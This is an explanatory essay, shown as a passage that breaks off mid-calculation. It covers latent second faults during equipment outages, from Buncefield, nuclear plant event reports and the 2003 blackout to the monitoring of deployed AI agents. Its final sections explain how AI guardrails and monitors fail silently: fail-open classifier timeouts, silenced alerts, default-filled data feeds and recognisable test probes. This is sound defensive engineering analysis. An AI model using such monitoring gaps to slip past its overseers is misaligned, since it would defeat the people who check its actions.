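According to ARIA, a French database of industrial accidents, the gauge stuck at about two-thirds of the tank's capacity, a level that did not look odd. The gauge also fed three high-level alarms, none of which could sound while it was stuck below their settings. The supervisors relied on these alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full, so they had kept using the gauge much as before, even though they had repeatedly freed it when it stuck.

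The gauge failed fourteen times in 102 days, or about once a week. If it was equally likely to stick at any time, the chance of its sticking during a filling operation of nearly 11 hours was about 6 percent. The chance was probably higher, since a gauge has more opportunity to stick while the level is moving. That risk is far too high if the gauge is the only working protection against an overflow, but it might be tolerable with a reliable switch as backup, and the supervisors had no reason to think they lacked one.

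The supervisors had no good way of learning how often the gauge failed. They did not record the 14 failures in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how frequent they were. Stowing made the gauge appear to work again, so the next shift saw nothing wrong. If the failures were spread evenly among the depot's eight supervisors, each would have dealt with fewer than two. A shift-change review could have pooled these experiences, but the handover was short, and the form was designed for only one of the three pipelines.

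The stuck gauge masked the overfilling because it neither showed the rising level nor triggered the alarms. It did not mask the missing padlock, a latent fault that would have gone unnoticed even with a perfect gauge. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the unreliable gauge made the depot more dependent on the switch, but the switch was often inoperable, which made the depot more dependent on the gauge. Because the depot could rely on neither, its overall control of tank filling was seriously weakened.

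Comparing the flow rate with the displayed level could have exposed the stuck gauge. At the delivery's earlier rate of 550 cubic metres an hour, the level should have risen by about 9 percent of the tank's capacity every hour, but the display did not change for two and a half hours. However, the supervisors could not see the flow rate in that pipeline, and there is evidence that they were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. The display for tank 912 was also at or near the back of a stack of four windows on the only screen. Later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm if the level did not change while a tank was supposed to be filling.

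The supervisors tried to protect themselves. They brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind them when tanks were getting full. One of them asked for a second high-level switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. The request was sensible, but a second switch of the same model, fitted by Motherwell, would probably have lacked a padlock too.

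## Time limits, substitute checks and return to service

The Buncefield depot ran tank 912 for 102 days with a gauge that kept sticking. The longer people run equipment with a known fault, the more likely something else will fail before it is repaired. A repair deadline limits this risk, and a substitute check is supposed to stand in for the instrument until the repair. Neither helps much if the instrument is still broken when it returns to service.

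### The chance of a second fault during an outage

Suppose an instrument has the same small chance, λ, of failing in any given hour. Its chance of surviving one hour is 1 − λ, and its chance of surviving T hours is (1 − λ)^T, which for small λ is almost exactly exp(−λT). The chance that it fails at some point during those T hours is:

1 − exp(−λT)

If λ is 0.0001 per hour, the instrument fails about once every 10,000 hours, or 14 months. The outages in the table include the three days airlines had to replace a 777's air data unit after a status message. The last column assumes that four separate things could each fail at this rate, such as another part of the flagged instrument, its backup, the alarm system and the monitored process.

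| Length of outage | λT | Chance that one item fails | Chance that at least one of four fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 0.0072 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 30 days | 0.072 | 7% | 25% |
| Four years | 3.5 | 97% | Almost 100% |

For short outages, the risk is nearly proportional to their length, so ten outages of 72 hours carry about the same total risk as one of 30 days. A limit on the length of each outage therefore doesn't limit the total risk for the year.

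The formula assumes that λ stays constant, but it is probably higher during a repair because technicians are handling cables, cards and software close to the equipment that still works. This risk is also a reason to avoid very short deadlines, since people make more mistakes in a hurry.

### Why the sibling needs a check at once

The formula also assumes that the two failures are unrelated. Suppose instead that 5 percent of an instrument's failures have a cause that also disables its sibling, the matching instrument that measures the same thing. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. When the first instrument fails, there is a 5 percent chance that the sibling has failed too at the start of the outage. The chance of an unrelated failure would take about three weeks to reach 5 percent.

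With a 72-hour deadline, the total chance that the sibling is broken by the end of the outage is:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.0072) = 5.7 percent

| What staff do | Chance that the sibling is broken by the end |
|---|---|
| Repair the first instrument within 72 hours, without testing the sibling | 5.7% |
| Repair the first instrument within 24 hours, without testing the sibling | 5.2% |
| Test the sibling at once, fix it if necessary, and repair the first instrument within 72 hours | 0.7% |

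Cutting the deadline by two thirds reduces the risk very little here, but one prompt test removes most of it. The sibling instrument may also have failed independently since its last test. If it fails silently at the same rate and technicians test it every 90 days, there is about a 10 percent chance that it is already broken on a randomly chosen day.

The test must be able to reveal a shared fault. At Waterford, both radiation monitors depended on the same faulty calibration procedure, so repeating it on the second monitor would not have revealed the problem. A reading from a different kind of instrument, or calibration by an independent method, would be a better check.

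### Inoperability rules at nuclear plants

The technical specifications, which are the operating rules in an American reactor's licence, follow much the same reasoning, although a particular limit may not have been calculated this way. When staff find that a required monitor cannot do its job, they declare it inoperable and usually have a limited time to restore it. If they miss that limit, they must take the prescribed action, which for some equipment means shutting down the reactor.

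Until then they may have to carry out a compensatory measure. For a radiation monitor this is often a grab sample, which a technician collects by hand and analyses in a laboratory. A grab sample can be more accurate than the monitor, but it measures only one moment. If a technician takes one every eight hours, and a puff of radioactive gas passes in an hour, there is a one in eight chance that a sample catches it. A continuing leak is much easier to catch, since the next sample will be four hours away on average.

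Operators also need to know what is already out of service before they take anything else out. The NRC's advice on this is Regulatory Guide 1.47, which covers control-room displays of bypassed and inoperable safety systems. Revision 1, issued in February 2010, replaced the original of May 1973. It was still the latest edition in the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, when staff last updated the list in March 2025.

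The guide endorses the engineering standard IEEE 603-1991 as part of an acceptable way to meet the regulations, some of which date from after the Three Mile Island accident. According to NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, staff examined Revision 1 in November 2015 and found nothing that required a change. They thought the guide might need an update if the regulations adopted the 2009 version of the standard.

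In *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems*, Schwencer (1984), the head of an NRC licensing branch, explained the original guide to the company building the River Bend plant in Louisiana. Under the guide, the display should come on automatically for any safety system that staff expect to bypass or disable more than once a year, including for routine tests. For rarer cases, it might be enough for an operator to switch on the indicator by hand and for staff to test the system before putting it back into service.

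The NRC preferred automatic displays because it had found manual status boards "very susceptible to human errors". An operator has to remember to change the board when a pump goes out of service and when it comes back. Schwencer wrote that personnel errors had been disabling safety systems at an excessive rate for several years. Staff had taken systems out of service incorrectly or returned systems to service that did not work, even though the NRC already required a second person to verify the systems' status.

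River Bend's owner and the NRC disagreed about supporting equipment. An emergency diesel generator needs cooling water, which the plant had a safety-grade water system to supply. If operators took part of that system out of service, the water system's indicator came on but the generator's did not, so an operator looking at the generator's indicator would have seen no problem.

The owner argued that the ordinary water system could still cool the generator. The NRC agreed that it might, but said nobody could count on ordinary equipment in an accident, when the plant might also lose its outside power supply. It accepted a separate "degraded" signal for this case, as long as the signal was continuous. This seems a sensible compromise, because the signal shows a problem that a dark indicator would have hidden, without overstating it as "inoperable".

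The owner could have used spare lights for the new signal and had operators switch them on by hand. The NRC wanted the lights to come on automatically, for the same reason as before. River Bend already had one annunciator window for each safety system, with a grid of smaller lights underneath for individual components. A second bypass in the same system would leave the window unchanged but could turn on another of the smaller lights.

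Such a display mainly records what people have deliberately disabled. River Bend's could also detect some misaligned valves and lost power supplies, but only where equipment had suitable sensors. A radiation detector that slowly drifted out of calibration would not light any indicator.

### Substitute checks that nobody carried out

On 28 February 1980, a monitor that measured radioactive particles in air vented from the containment was out of service at Unit 2 of the Zion plant in Illinois. The plant's rules required a grab sample every shift, but nobody took one on the second shift. In NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1980), the plant attributed this to a misunderstanding between the operating and radiation protection departments about whether the monitor was to be taken out of service. Someone later noticed the missed sample while reviewing the out-of-service surveillance sheet.

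Zion told both departments to be clearer about the status of monitors. On 8 July 1981, staff at Unit 1 missed another sample. This time, according to NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1981), the departments had misunderstood each other's use of "out of service" and "inoperative". The rule required a sample each shift if the monitor was "out of service". Someone who heard that the monitor was inoperative, but thought that nobody had formally removed it from service, could have concluded that the rule did not apply yet.

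Zion reported no safety consequences in either case, and the evidence for this is stronger in the 1980 case. The monitor's reading on the shift before and the sample on the shift after both showed little radioactivity, and the plant was not venting air during the missed shift, so there was probably nothing to detect. In 1981, the samples before and after the gap were normal, but a brief release between them might not have affected either one.

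If the shifts lasted eight hours, missing one sample left about 16 hours between checks. In both cases, reviewers found the omission only afterwards, when it was too late to take the sample. It happened again within 17 months, which suggests that reminding people to communicate was a weak remedy. A single log entry that both declared the monitor inoperable and scheduled a named technician to take the next sample might have worked better.

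Repairing one instrument can require taking another out of service. In September 1982, while Unit 1 of the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan was not producing power, a channel that measured radioactive gas in the containment failed and gave a falsely high reading. Staff declared the channel inoperable, but to find the fault they also had to take the neighbouring channel, which measured radioactive particles, out of service. NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1982) records that this left the plant short of what its technical specifications required.

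The particle channel had not failed, but while both channels were out of service, neither could have revealed a problem in the containment. The formula gives the chance of losing a backup by accident, but at Cook the repair made the loss certain. Staff were not purging air from the containment at the time, which reduced the risk. Anyone planning such a repair can find out beforehand which other instruments will have to go out of service and arrange substitutes for those too.

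The fault at Cook was in an input/output card. Monitors of this kind have a small radioactive check source that moves in front of the detector to test it, and the faulty card was holding the source there. The high reading therefore came from the check source, and the detector was probably working. Technicians replaced the card and verified that the system worked correctly before returning it to service.

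### July 1991: a filter change and a closed valve

People stop treating an instrument as suspect once it returns to service, so a fault that remains can last a long time. At an American nuclear plant in July 1991, two chemistry analysts spent eight minutes changing the filter in a radiation monitor and apparently left its inlet valve closed. For the next 22 hours, the monitor could not draw air from the lower part of the containment to detect small leaks of reactor coolant. This account comes from the plant's own investigation, NRC's *Unit 1 Lower Containment Radiation Monitor in service with Inlet Valve Closed* (1991).

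| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:10 a.m., 14 July | Operators block the monitor, and analysts begin changing its filter |
| 10:18 a.m. | Operators unblock the monitor and end the outage |
| About 10:20 a.m. | Readings drop sharply on all three channels |
| 11:56 p.m. to 12:13 a.m. | Operators block the monitor again while analysts take an air sample |
| 1:23 to 2:16 a.m., 15 July | Operators block it again for a repeat sample |
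| 8:06 a.m. | Operators block it for the next filter change |
| 8:20 a.m. | Chemistry staff report that the inlet valve is closed |
| 12:39 p.m. | Operators declare a substitute monitor operable |
| 6:10 p.m. | The original monitor passes its test and returns to service |

Between the day and evening shifts, the recorded reading fell from 40,000 counts a minute to 900. An assistant shift supervisor noticed the drop and attributed it to the filter change, a natural guess because a new filter has not yet collected any radioactive particles. But the noble gas reading had also fallen, and the filter change would not explain that, because noble gases such as xenon pass through a filter.

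The midnight sample also contained much less noble gas than usual. The chemistry shift supervisor suspected an error and asked for another sample. When it gave the same result, the supervisor assumed that someone had recently purged the containment with fresh air, but did not check. The two samples probably agreed because analysts had taken both through the monitor with the valve closed. The second sample would then have confirmed only that the first analysis was accurate.

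An alarm should have revealed the closed valve within minutes. With the inlet shut, the monitor's pump normally pulled a vacuum of 19 inches, above the alarm's setting of 12. During the investigation, a mechanic changed the filters, closed the valve and found that the pump pulled only 7 inches, so the alarm stayed silent. He thought a misaligned filter assembly was letting in air from the building outside the containment. After he aligned it correctly, the alarm worked.

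This is a reconstruction, because the alarm had also worked when the investigators first tested it. If it is right, one filter change caused two faults, and the leak past the filter masked the closed valve. Something similar had happened to the plant's upper containment monitor two years earlier, when a missing rubber seal let in enough air to keep the alarm silent. The NRC files include the plant's admission that its response to that event was inadequate.

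Both analysts said a second person had verified the valves, and both signed a worksheet to that effect. They signed it after changing the filters on two monitors, when they might no longer have remembered which valves they had touched. They also worked without the written procedure in front of them, which the plant allowed for routine tasks. The procedure might not have helped, because it named the valves inconsistently, and anyone who followed it exactly would have disabled the monitor.

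The plant added a test of the whole instrument to the procedure. Analysts would record the readings, close the inlet, start the pump, confirm that the alarm sounded, and record the vacuum. After returning the monitor to service, they would record the readings again. The vacuum test would reveal a leak, but it requires someone to close the same valve that the analysts had left closed. The final reading is therefore essential, and on 14 July it would have revealed the problem almost immediately.

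Operators redirected the upper containment monitor to the lower part of the building as a substitute, but its test source was too weak to stand out against the high background reading. Within about two and a half hours, the plant had revised the procedure to waive the source test and declared the monitor operable. The high background was some evidence that the detector responded to radiation, but the plant then relied on the monitor for more than five hours without the test that would normally have confirmed it was working.

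Another substitute check depended on the original monitor. Every 12 hours, operators calculated how much water had collected in the containment's sumps, which was the plant's only other way of finding very small leaks. They completed this check at 12:48 a.m., but later ruled it invalid because of the closed valve and had to repeat it. The records therefore contained a completed but invalid leak check for 14 hours after midnight.

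The investigators concluded that the event had not endangered anyone, because the plant had several other ways of detecting larger leaks. They also questioned whether the daily filter change was still necessary. Each change took only a few minutes, so the exposure time was trivial, but daily changes gave staff 365 chances a year to leave a valve in the wrong position. If they made this mistake once in 1,000 changes, it would happen about once every three years.

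### The state estimator on 14 August 2003

A software repair went wrong in a similar way on the afternoon of the great blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) coordinated grid reliability in a region that included the Ohio company FirstEnergy. Its state estimator, a program that normally ran every five minutes, combined measurements with a model of the grid to calculate voltages and power flows. A contingency analysis program then used these results to simulate what would happen if a line or power station failed next.

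| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 p.m. | The state estimator's solution contains too large an error |
| 1:00 to 1:07 p.m. | An analyst corrects the problem and gets good results from both programs |
| 2:02 p.m. | The Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio touches a tree and fails |
| About 2:40 p.m. | Staff discover that the state estimator has not been running automatically |
| 3:41 p.m. | Both programs have produced good results again |
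| 4:04 p.m. | Both programs are fully automatic again |
| About 4:06 p.m. | The cascade of failures begins |

The error at 12:15 came from a power line that was out of service but that the model still showed as in service, because nobody had yet set up the automatic link for its status. To investigate, the analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, and after fixing the problem he forgot to switch it back on. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, he went to lunch thinking he had restored the system.

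He had tested the calculation, which worked, but not the part he had disabled. Waiting five minutes to see whether the program ran again by itself would have been enough. In July 1991, the analysts also made their mistake in a step they had taken to make the work possible, and the filter they had come to change was new.

The Stuart-Atlanta line then caused the same problem, because its status was not automatically linked to MISO's model either. If the trigger had been on, the program would have failed to find a solution by about 2:07 p.m. Because the trigger had been forgotten, staff did not learn of the problem until about 2:40, roughly half an hour later. They spent the next hour finding the cause. At 3:09 an operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service, and they did not phone the neighbouring grid operator to check until about 3:29.

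The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that MISO could not give prompt early warnings that afternoon, but it is hard to say how much they would have helped. The Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant effect on FirstEnergy's part of the grid, and mattered only because it stopped the state estimator from working. The task force also mentions a contingency analysis at about 3 p.m. that showed several hundred violations, including some on FirstEnergy's system. This is hard to reconcile with the task force's statement that the program was effectively out of service, and suggests that MISO may have had warnings it did not act on.

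In a more serious failure, FirstEnergy's control-room alarms stopped shortly after 2:14 p.m. without the operators knowing. At 2:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and a backup took over automatically. But the alarm program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 and believed they had fixed it, because the start-up checks showed that every expected process was running.

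The alarm program was running but still frozen. The technicians did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving, and learned of the problem only when an operator told them at 3:42. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's major lines had failed after touching trees. A test alarm sent from the grid's measuring equipment to an operator's screen would have exposed the fault at 3:08. By 3:42, the only remaining fix was a complete restart. The operators decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information while the system was down.

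### What a deadline cannot reveal

A deadline limits how long a first fault can stay open, but it does not reveal a second one. It also usually starts when someone discovers the first fault. In July 1991, operators ended three outages while the inlet valve was closed. For more than 20 of the 22 hours, the monitor was officially in service and no deadline was in effect.

*Latent Catastrophe*, an essay on the mathematics website MathPages, gives an example that separates the effect of a time limit from the effect of a warning. An aircraft has two parts that can each fail without anyone noticing. If both fail, one more fault would be catastrophic. Mechanics inspect and repair both parts every 1,400 flight hours, and an average flight lasts 7.5 hours.

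Let the failure rates be λ₁ and λ₂, the inspection interval T and the length of a flight τ. After t hours, the chance that both parts have failed is about λ₁λ₂t². The average of t² over the whole interval is T²/3. Dividing by the length of a flight, as aviation engineers do to get a figure per flight hour, gives:

risk with inspections only = λ₁λ₂T² ÷ 3τ

Now suppose that the aircraft displays a "no dispatch" message when both parts have failed, so that mechanics must repair them before the next flight. One part can still remain broken for up to 1,400 hours, but the two can be broken together only until the end of the flight. The risk becomes:

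risk with inspections and a warning = λ₁λ₂T

| Arrangement | Average risk per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Inspection every 1,400 hours | 0.000000005 |
| The same inspections, with a warning when both parts have failed | 0.00000000008 |

The warning reduces the risk by a factor of about 63 without changing the inspection schedule. To achieve the same reduction with inspections alone, mechanics would have to inspect about every 177 hours, or eight times as often. The example assumes that the warning always works. The warning also has to stay off when only one part has failed, or it would mask the second failure.

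Different repair deadlines for single and double failures also work only if mechanics can tell the two apart. MathPages' *Dual Sensor or Channel Failure* describes a device with two channels, each with its own sensor. Mechanics have 500 hours to repair one failed sensor but only 150 hours if both have failed, and they must repair a completely dead channel before the next flight. With the failure rates in the example, the risk of losing the measurement altogether is about 0.00000023 per flight hour. If one warning light covered both sensors, mechanics would probably allow 500 hours in either case, and the risk would roughly double.

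## How a second fault hides in the monitoring of an AI system

Like MISO's state estimator, the monitors around a deployed AI system are mostly programs, and some are AI models themselves. Engineers have far less experience with them than with annunciators or radiation monitors. Rao, Keller and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found that best practices, validated methods and common terminology were all still at an early stage.

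### The monitoring chain

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that answers customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. An input classifier, usually a smaller model, checks each message for harmful content or attempts to manipulate the agent. An output classifier checks the reply before the customer gets it. Other monitors check the agent's written reasoning and its actions, often through the event log. Dashboards track the incoming data and the quality of the answers. When a monitor finds something suspicious, alerting software notifies an engineer or queues the session for human review.

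| Link | Unavailable | Degraded | What a second fault could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event logging | No records arrive | Records arrive late or with fields missing | Another server stops sending records, and a total that was already low falls a little further |
| Input and output classifiers | Messages get no verdict | Slow verdicts or many false alarms | The classifier starts to miss one kind of harmful message |
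| Monitors of reasoning and actions | Nothing checks what the agent does | The monitor receives the actions but not the reasoning | A tool stops recording the size of each refund |
| Drift and quality dashboards | Charts are blank or frozen | An estimate replaces one data feed | Customers' behaviour changes and the chart stays flat |
| Alert routing | Nobody gets notifications | Notifications are late, or silenced for one noisy monitor | The silence also covers a different monitor's alerts |
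| Human review | Nobody reads flagged sessions | Reviewers have a backlog | Fewer cases reach the queue, and the reviewers seem to be catching up |

The later stages of monitoring depend on the earlier ones. In Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models, classifiers check the content first. A second program then looks for signs of abuse, such as how often a customer's messages contain harmful content and how severe it is. According to Microsoft, authorised employees may then assess what these two stages have flagged. If the classifiers began to miss half of the harmful messages, the second program would have less evidence of abuse and the employees would get fewer cases, even though neither of these later stages had failed.

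A working link may also not cover everything people assume it does. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* describes four points at which its newer system can scan a model or agent for risks, so "the guardrail is on" could mean several things. API7, which makes a gateway for AI traffic, warns that its guardrails do not check uploaded or downloaded files. The usage record for a file still has a section for guardrail evidence, but that section stays empty. Someone could misread it as meaning that the guardrails checked the file and found nothing, when none of them ran.

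### From 97 percent to 42 percent

In this invented example, the company's agent handles 100,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are bad. Monitor A checks the agent's replies and has a recall of 0.9, meaning it catches 90 percent of the bad sessions. Monitor B checks the log of the agent's actions and has a recall of 0.7. If they miss sessions independently, the chance that both miss a given bad session is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so together they catch 97 percent.

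Monitor A then develops a fault that makes it raise thousands of false alarms. Engineers flag it and switch it off for five days, leaving only B, which catches 70 percent of the bad sessions. On the first day, somebody changes the logging software, and B stops receiving 40 percent of its records. If the records are lost at random, B now catches 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent of the bad sessions.

The count has to include false alerts, because the people watching the total can't tell them from true ones in advance. Suppose A normally raises 200 alerts a day and B raises 100, all on different sessions.

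| State | Bad sessions caught per day | Bad sessions missed per day | False alerts per day | All alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors working | 97 | 3 | 300 | 397 |
| A switched off | 70 | 30 | 100 | 170 |
| A switched off, B missing 40% of its records | 42 | 58 | 60 | 102 |

Everyone expected fewer alerts with A switched off, so 102 a day looks normal. Switching A off added 27 missed sessions a day, which the company chose to accept. The lost records add another 28 a day that nobody chose, or 140 over the five days.

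The vaguer the expectation, the easier it is to miss the second fault. If an engineer had worked out beforehand that B alone should produce about 170 alerts a day, she would have noticed the problem on the first day. Random variation in that count has a standard deviation of about 13 (the square root of 170), so 102 is about five standard deviations too low. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked for something similar, a performance baseline with a set deviation that triggers a review. The baseline has to change when a monitor goes out of service, or it will be wrong for as long as the outage lasts.

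Counting alerts works less well on a small service. With one fiftieth of the traffic, B would be expected to raise 3.4 alerts a day but would raise about 2, and the shortfall would take roughly 16 days to reach three standard deviations. By then A would have been back for more than a week. Comparing the number of sessions B processed with the number the agent handled is much quicker, because a ratio of 60 percent is obvious within an hour even if there are no bad sessions. The count of sessions the agent handled must come from somewhere other than the damaged log, such as the billing system.

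Software has one advantage over a tank gauge, because once A works again, engineers can run it over the saved sessions from the outage and find some of what they missed. But if the sessions are in the same log that lost 40 percent of its records, A can only check the remaining 60 percent. The company would then belatedly catch 0.97 × 0.6 = 58 percent of the bad sessions, and might well believe it had caught 97 percent.

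### When a classifier does not answer in time

A classifier that checks messages while the customer waits adds a delay. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, documentation for its AI guardrails, puts this delay at about 500 milliseconds for a typical request and more for a long one. Designers therefore set a time limit for the check and decide whether the system should let the request continue unchecked (fail-open) or stop it (fail-closed) when time runs out.

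Azure OpenAI's main content filter fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The response has status code 200, the same as an ordinary success. The only sign is an error object inside the response, which Microsoft advises developers to check for. A dashboard that counts failed requests would not show the outage.

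LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models from many companies, blocks requests by default when a guardrail fails. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* explains that a guardrail is usually a security control. Operators can instead let requests through either only when the guardrail is unreachable or after any guardrail error. The documentation calls the second option "a complete bypass on failure" and recommends it only to operators who need availability more than security.

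Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier times out at random on 0.5 percent of all requests. The classifier then fails to classify about 5,000 requests a day, about five of them harmful.

| Rule | Harmful requests let through after a timeout | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | 5 | 0 |
| Fail-closed | 0 | 4,995 |

Fail-closed is the better choice if one harmful request does more harm than about 1,000 wrongly refused ones. That is probably the case for an agent that can move money, but not for a chatbot that suggests recipes. The timeouts may not be random, though. Cloudflare splits long messages into pieces and checks each one, which can take longer, so long messages are more likely to hit a time limit. If harmful requests tend to be long, fail-open lets through more than five of them.

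Retrying can reduce both problems. LiteLLM allows up to five retries after certain connection failures and timeouts. Each retry gets the full time limit, so with a five-second limit and one retry, a customer can wait ten seconds. If each attempt timed out independently, one retry would cut unanswered requests from 5,000 a day to 25. But a classifier that is slow because it is overloaded will probably be slow again, and the retries add to its load.

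Faults are harder to mask when a system fails closed, because thousands of refused customers will complain. When it fails open, faults are easy to miss unless someone counts the unchecked requests. LiteLLM records every bypass as a critical-level log entry with the request's identifier, so a team can set an alert on it. Suppose the team knows that the classifier is slow and silences the alert for the weekend. If the classifier then fails completely, the share of unchecked requests rises from 0.5 percent to 100 percent and no alert goes off. An alert set to trigger above 2 percent would have stayed off during the known fault and gone off when the new one began.

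A fail-closed setting can hide a fault in a different way. TrueFoundry, which makes another gateway, has an "Enforce" setting that blocks a request both when the guardrail finds a violation and when the guardrail itself has a problem. If a dashboard adds the two together, the service in the example would show about 5,900 blocked requests a day, of which only 900 are real violations. If violations doubled, the total would rise by only 15 percent, and an engineer who knew about the timeouts would probably blame them for the increase.

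A single product can fail closed under some settings and fail open under others, which is easy to overlook. In Cloudflare's guardrails, an operator sets each category of harm to "block", "flag" or "ignore". If any category is set to "block" and the classifier doesn't respond, the gateway stops the request. If the categories are only set to "flag", the request goes ahead unevaluated. An operator whose classifier is blocking too many harmless messages might sensibly change every "block" to "flag" until someone can fix it, but this also switches the system from fail-closed to fail-open. If the classifier later stops responding, the flags stop too, and the operator may think the original fault has cleared.

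Fiddler sells a guardrail that works with LiteLLM and has separate settings for two kinds of failure. By default, it blocks a request if LiteLLM can't reach Fiddler's server, but lets the request through if the server answers and one of its internal checks times out. An engineer who tested the guardrail by disconnecting the server would see requests blocked, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the whole guardrail fails closed.

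### A flagged data feed with a default value

Many monitors and models need a complete set of inputs. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* notes that some models can't handle missing entries, so engineers commonly fill the gaps with default values. They have to choose the defaults carefully to avoid changing the model's predictions. A typical value, such as the recent average, usually disturbs the predictions least, but it is also the hardest to notice on a dashboard.

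Suppose the company's refund monitor uses the age of each customer's account, because new accounts are riskier. A drift dashboard raises an alert when a day's average account age is more than three standard deviations from the mean of the previous seven daily averages. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a rolling rule of this kind. In the week before the fault, the daily averages are 198, 202, 200, 199, 201, 203 and 197 days, with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 2.

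The feed then breaks. Engineers flag it and set every account's age to 200 days. Over the next week, many new accounts start asking for refunds.

| Day | True average age | Average on the dashboard | Range without an alert | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (feed replaced) | 200 | 200 | 194 to 206 | No |
| 4 | 170 | 200 | 195 to 205 | No |
| 8 | 130 | 200 | Exactly 200 | No |
| 9 (feed restored) | 120 | 120 | Exactly 200 | Yes |

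The dashboard's line is flat from the first day because it now plots a constant. The same substitution makes the refund monitor treat every new account as if it were 200 days old. As a result, the dashboard doesn't show the change in customers, and the monitor handles that change less well.

By day 8 the comparison window contains only the default value, so the standard deviation is zero and any other value will set off an alert. When the feed returns on day 9, even a normal average of 201 would trigger one. An engineer who knows this will expect an alert and may clear it without looking at the average, which is the first evidence of the new accounts. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, points out that detecting drift does not establish its cause. The obvious explanation for this alert is the repair that has just finished.

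Simple validity checks don't catch a well-chosen default. Google's course material on machine learning suggests rules such as requiring every user rating to be between 1 and 5, and a default rating of 3 would pass. It would also pass a check for missing values, because it fills the gaps. *Drifter* (2023), a system for monitoring the inputs to recommendation models, also measures cardinality, the number of different values in a feed, which would fall from hundreds to one on the first day. If the default fills only some of the entries, a real change in the average still shows, but it looks smaller. With 30 percent of ages replaced, a true fall of 80 days in the average appears on the dashboard as a fall of 56.

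The best remedy is probably to store a separate mark beside each substituted value, much as a "no data" field would have helped in the iFIX example. The dashboard could then omit those values and show a gap, which nobody would mistake for a steady reading, though it wouldn't show what the customers are doing either.

Leaving the gaps unfilled also caused problems at Meta. Shankar and colleagues report that engineers there used to get an alert when the share of non-missing values in a feed dropped by more than 30 percent. The engineers got too many false alerts, so they silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method. Meta's models can have tens of thousands of input features, so some are almost always broken, and a model can often tolerate the loss of an unimportant one.

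Retraining a model on faulty data can create a second fault that remains after engineers repair the data. Meta retrains many models every few hours or days, often before anyone has fixed a broken feed. Each new version must perform well on a held-out set of recent data. Shankar and colleagues point out that the same fault has probably corrupted that data too, so the bad version passes. When engineers repair the feed, performance can drop again because the model has adjusted to the corrupted values. Anyone who closes the incident once the feed looks healthy will miss this second fault. Engineers would need to test the current model on repaired data before trusting it again.

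### Known-answer probes

The faults in these examples are hard to notice because nobody knows how many bad sessions there were. Engineers can avoid this problem with a known-answer probe, a harmless test case with a known correct verdict that they send through the whole chain. A heartbeat would show only that the monitor was running. For the refund agent, the probe might be a made-up session in which a dummy customer gets a refund for a nonexistent order, with no real money involved. The monitor should catch it, the alerting software should pass it on, and it should appear in the reviewers' queue. Reactor staff test a radiation monitor in much the same way when they move a small radioactive source in front of the detector.

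If a monitor has recall r and handles each probe independently, the binomial distribution gives the chance that it catches exactly k of n probes:

P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

With 50 probes, a monitor with a recall of 0.9 catches 45 on average, and one that has fallen to 0.6 catches 30. Engineers need a limit somewhere between the two. If they investigate whenever the monitor catches 38 or fewer, adding up the terms of the formula gives the last row of this table:

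| Number of probes | Investigate if the monitor catches | Chance of a false alarm at recall 0.9 | Chance of overlooking a fall to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 or fewer | 7% | 17% |
| 20 | 15 or fewer | 4% | 5% |
| 50 | 38 or fewer | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Fifty probes therefore separate the two cases very well. Running them daily would cause about one false alarm a year, which is tolerable, while running them hourly would cause about 28. In the earlier example, monitor B should have caught 35 of 50 probes and would have caught 21 after losing its records. If 28 or fewer catches triggered an alarm, a single run would have had a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm before the loss and a 1.6 percent chance of missing the loss after it.

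Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If recall falls from 0.9 to 0.8, a test with the same 50 probes and the same limit of 38 detects the drop only 29 percent of the time. Seven daily runs with fresh probes each time would raise the chance of detecting it at least once to about 91 percent. Reusing the same 50 probes would mostly give the same result each time.

The binomial calculation also assumes that faults affect the probes at random. If the lost records all come from one group of servers and the probes all go through another, the monitor will catch as many probes as before. Engineers therefore have to spread the probes over the routes that real sessions take. A label that marks a session as a test can also skew the results if some part of the chain treats labelled sessions differently. The team could instead keep a private list of the probes' identifiers and use it to remove the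 probes after the last link. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the probes, and the results will then overstate how carefully they read everything else.

Above all, probes test only the kinds of cases someone thought to include. A monitor could catch all 50 probes and still miss a new type of bad session every time. A probe set also needs some harmless sessions, because a broken monitor that flags everything would get a perfect score on the bad ones.

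### Where the comparison with physical sensors fails

A pressure gauge has an accuracy that depends mostly on the gauge. A monitor's recall depends on what it is monitoring. Suppose one catches 95 percent of a common kind of bad session and 45 percent of a rare kind. When the common kind makes up 90 percent of the total, overall recall is:

(0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.45) = 0.90

If the rare kind then grows to 70 percent, recall becomes:

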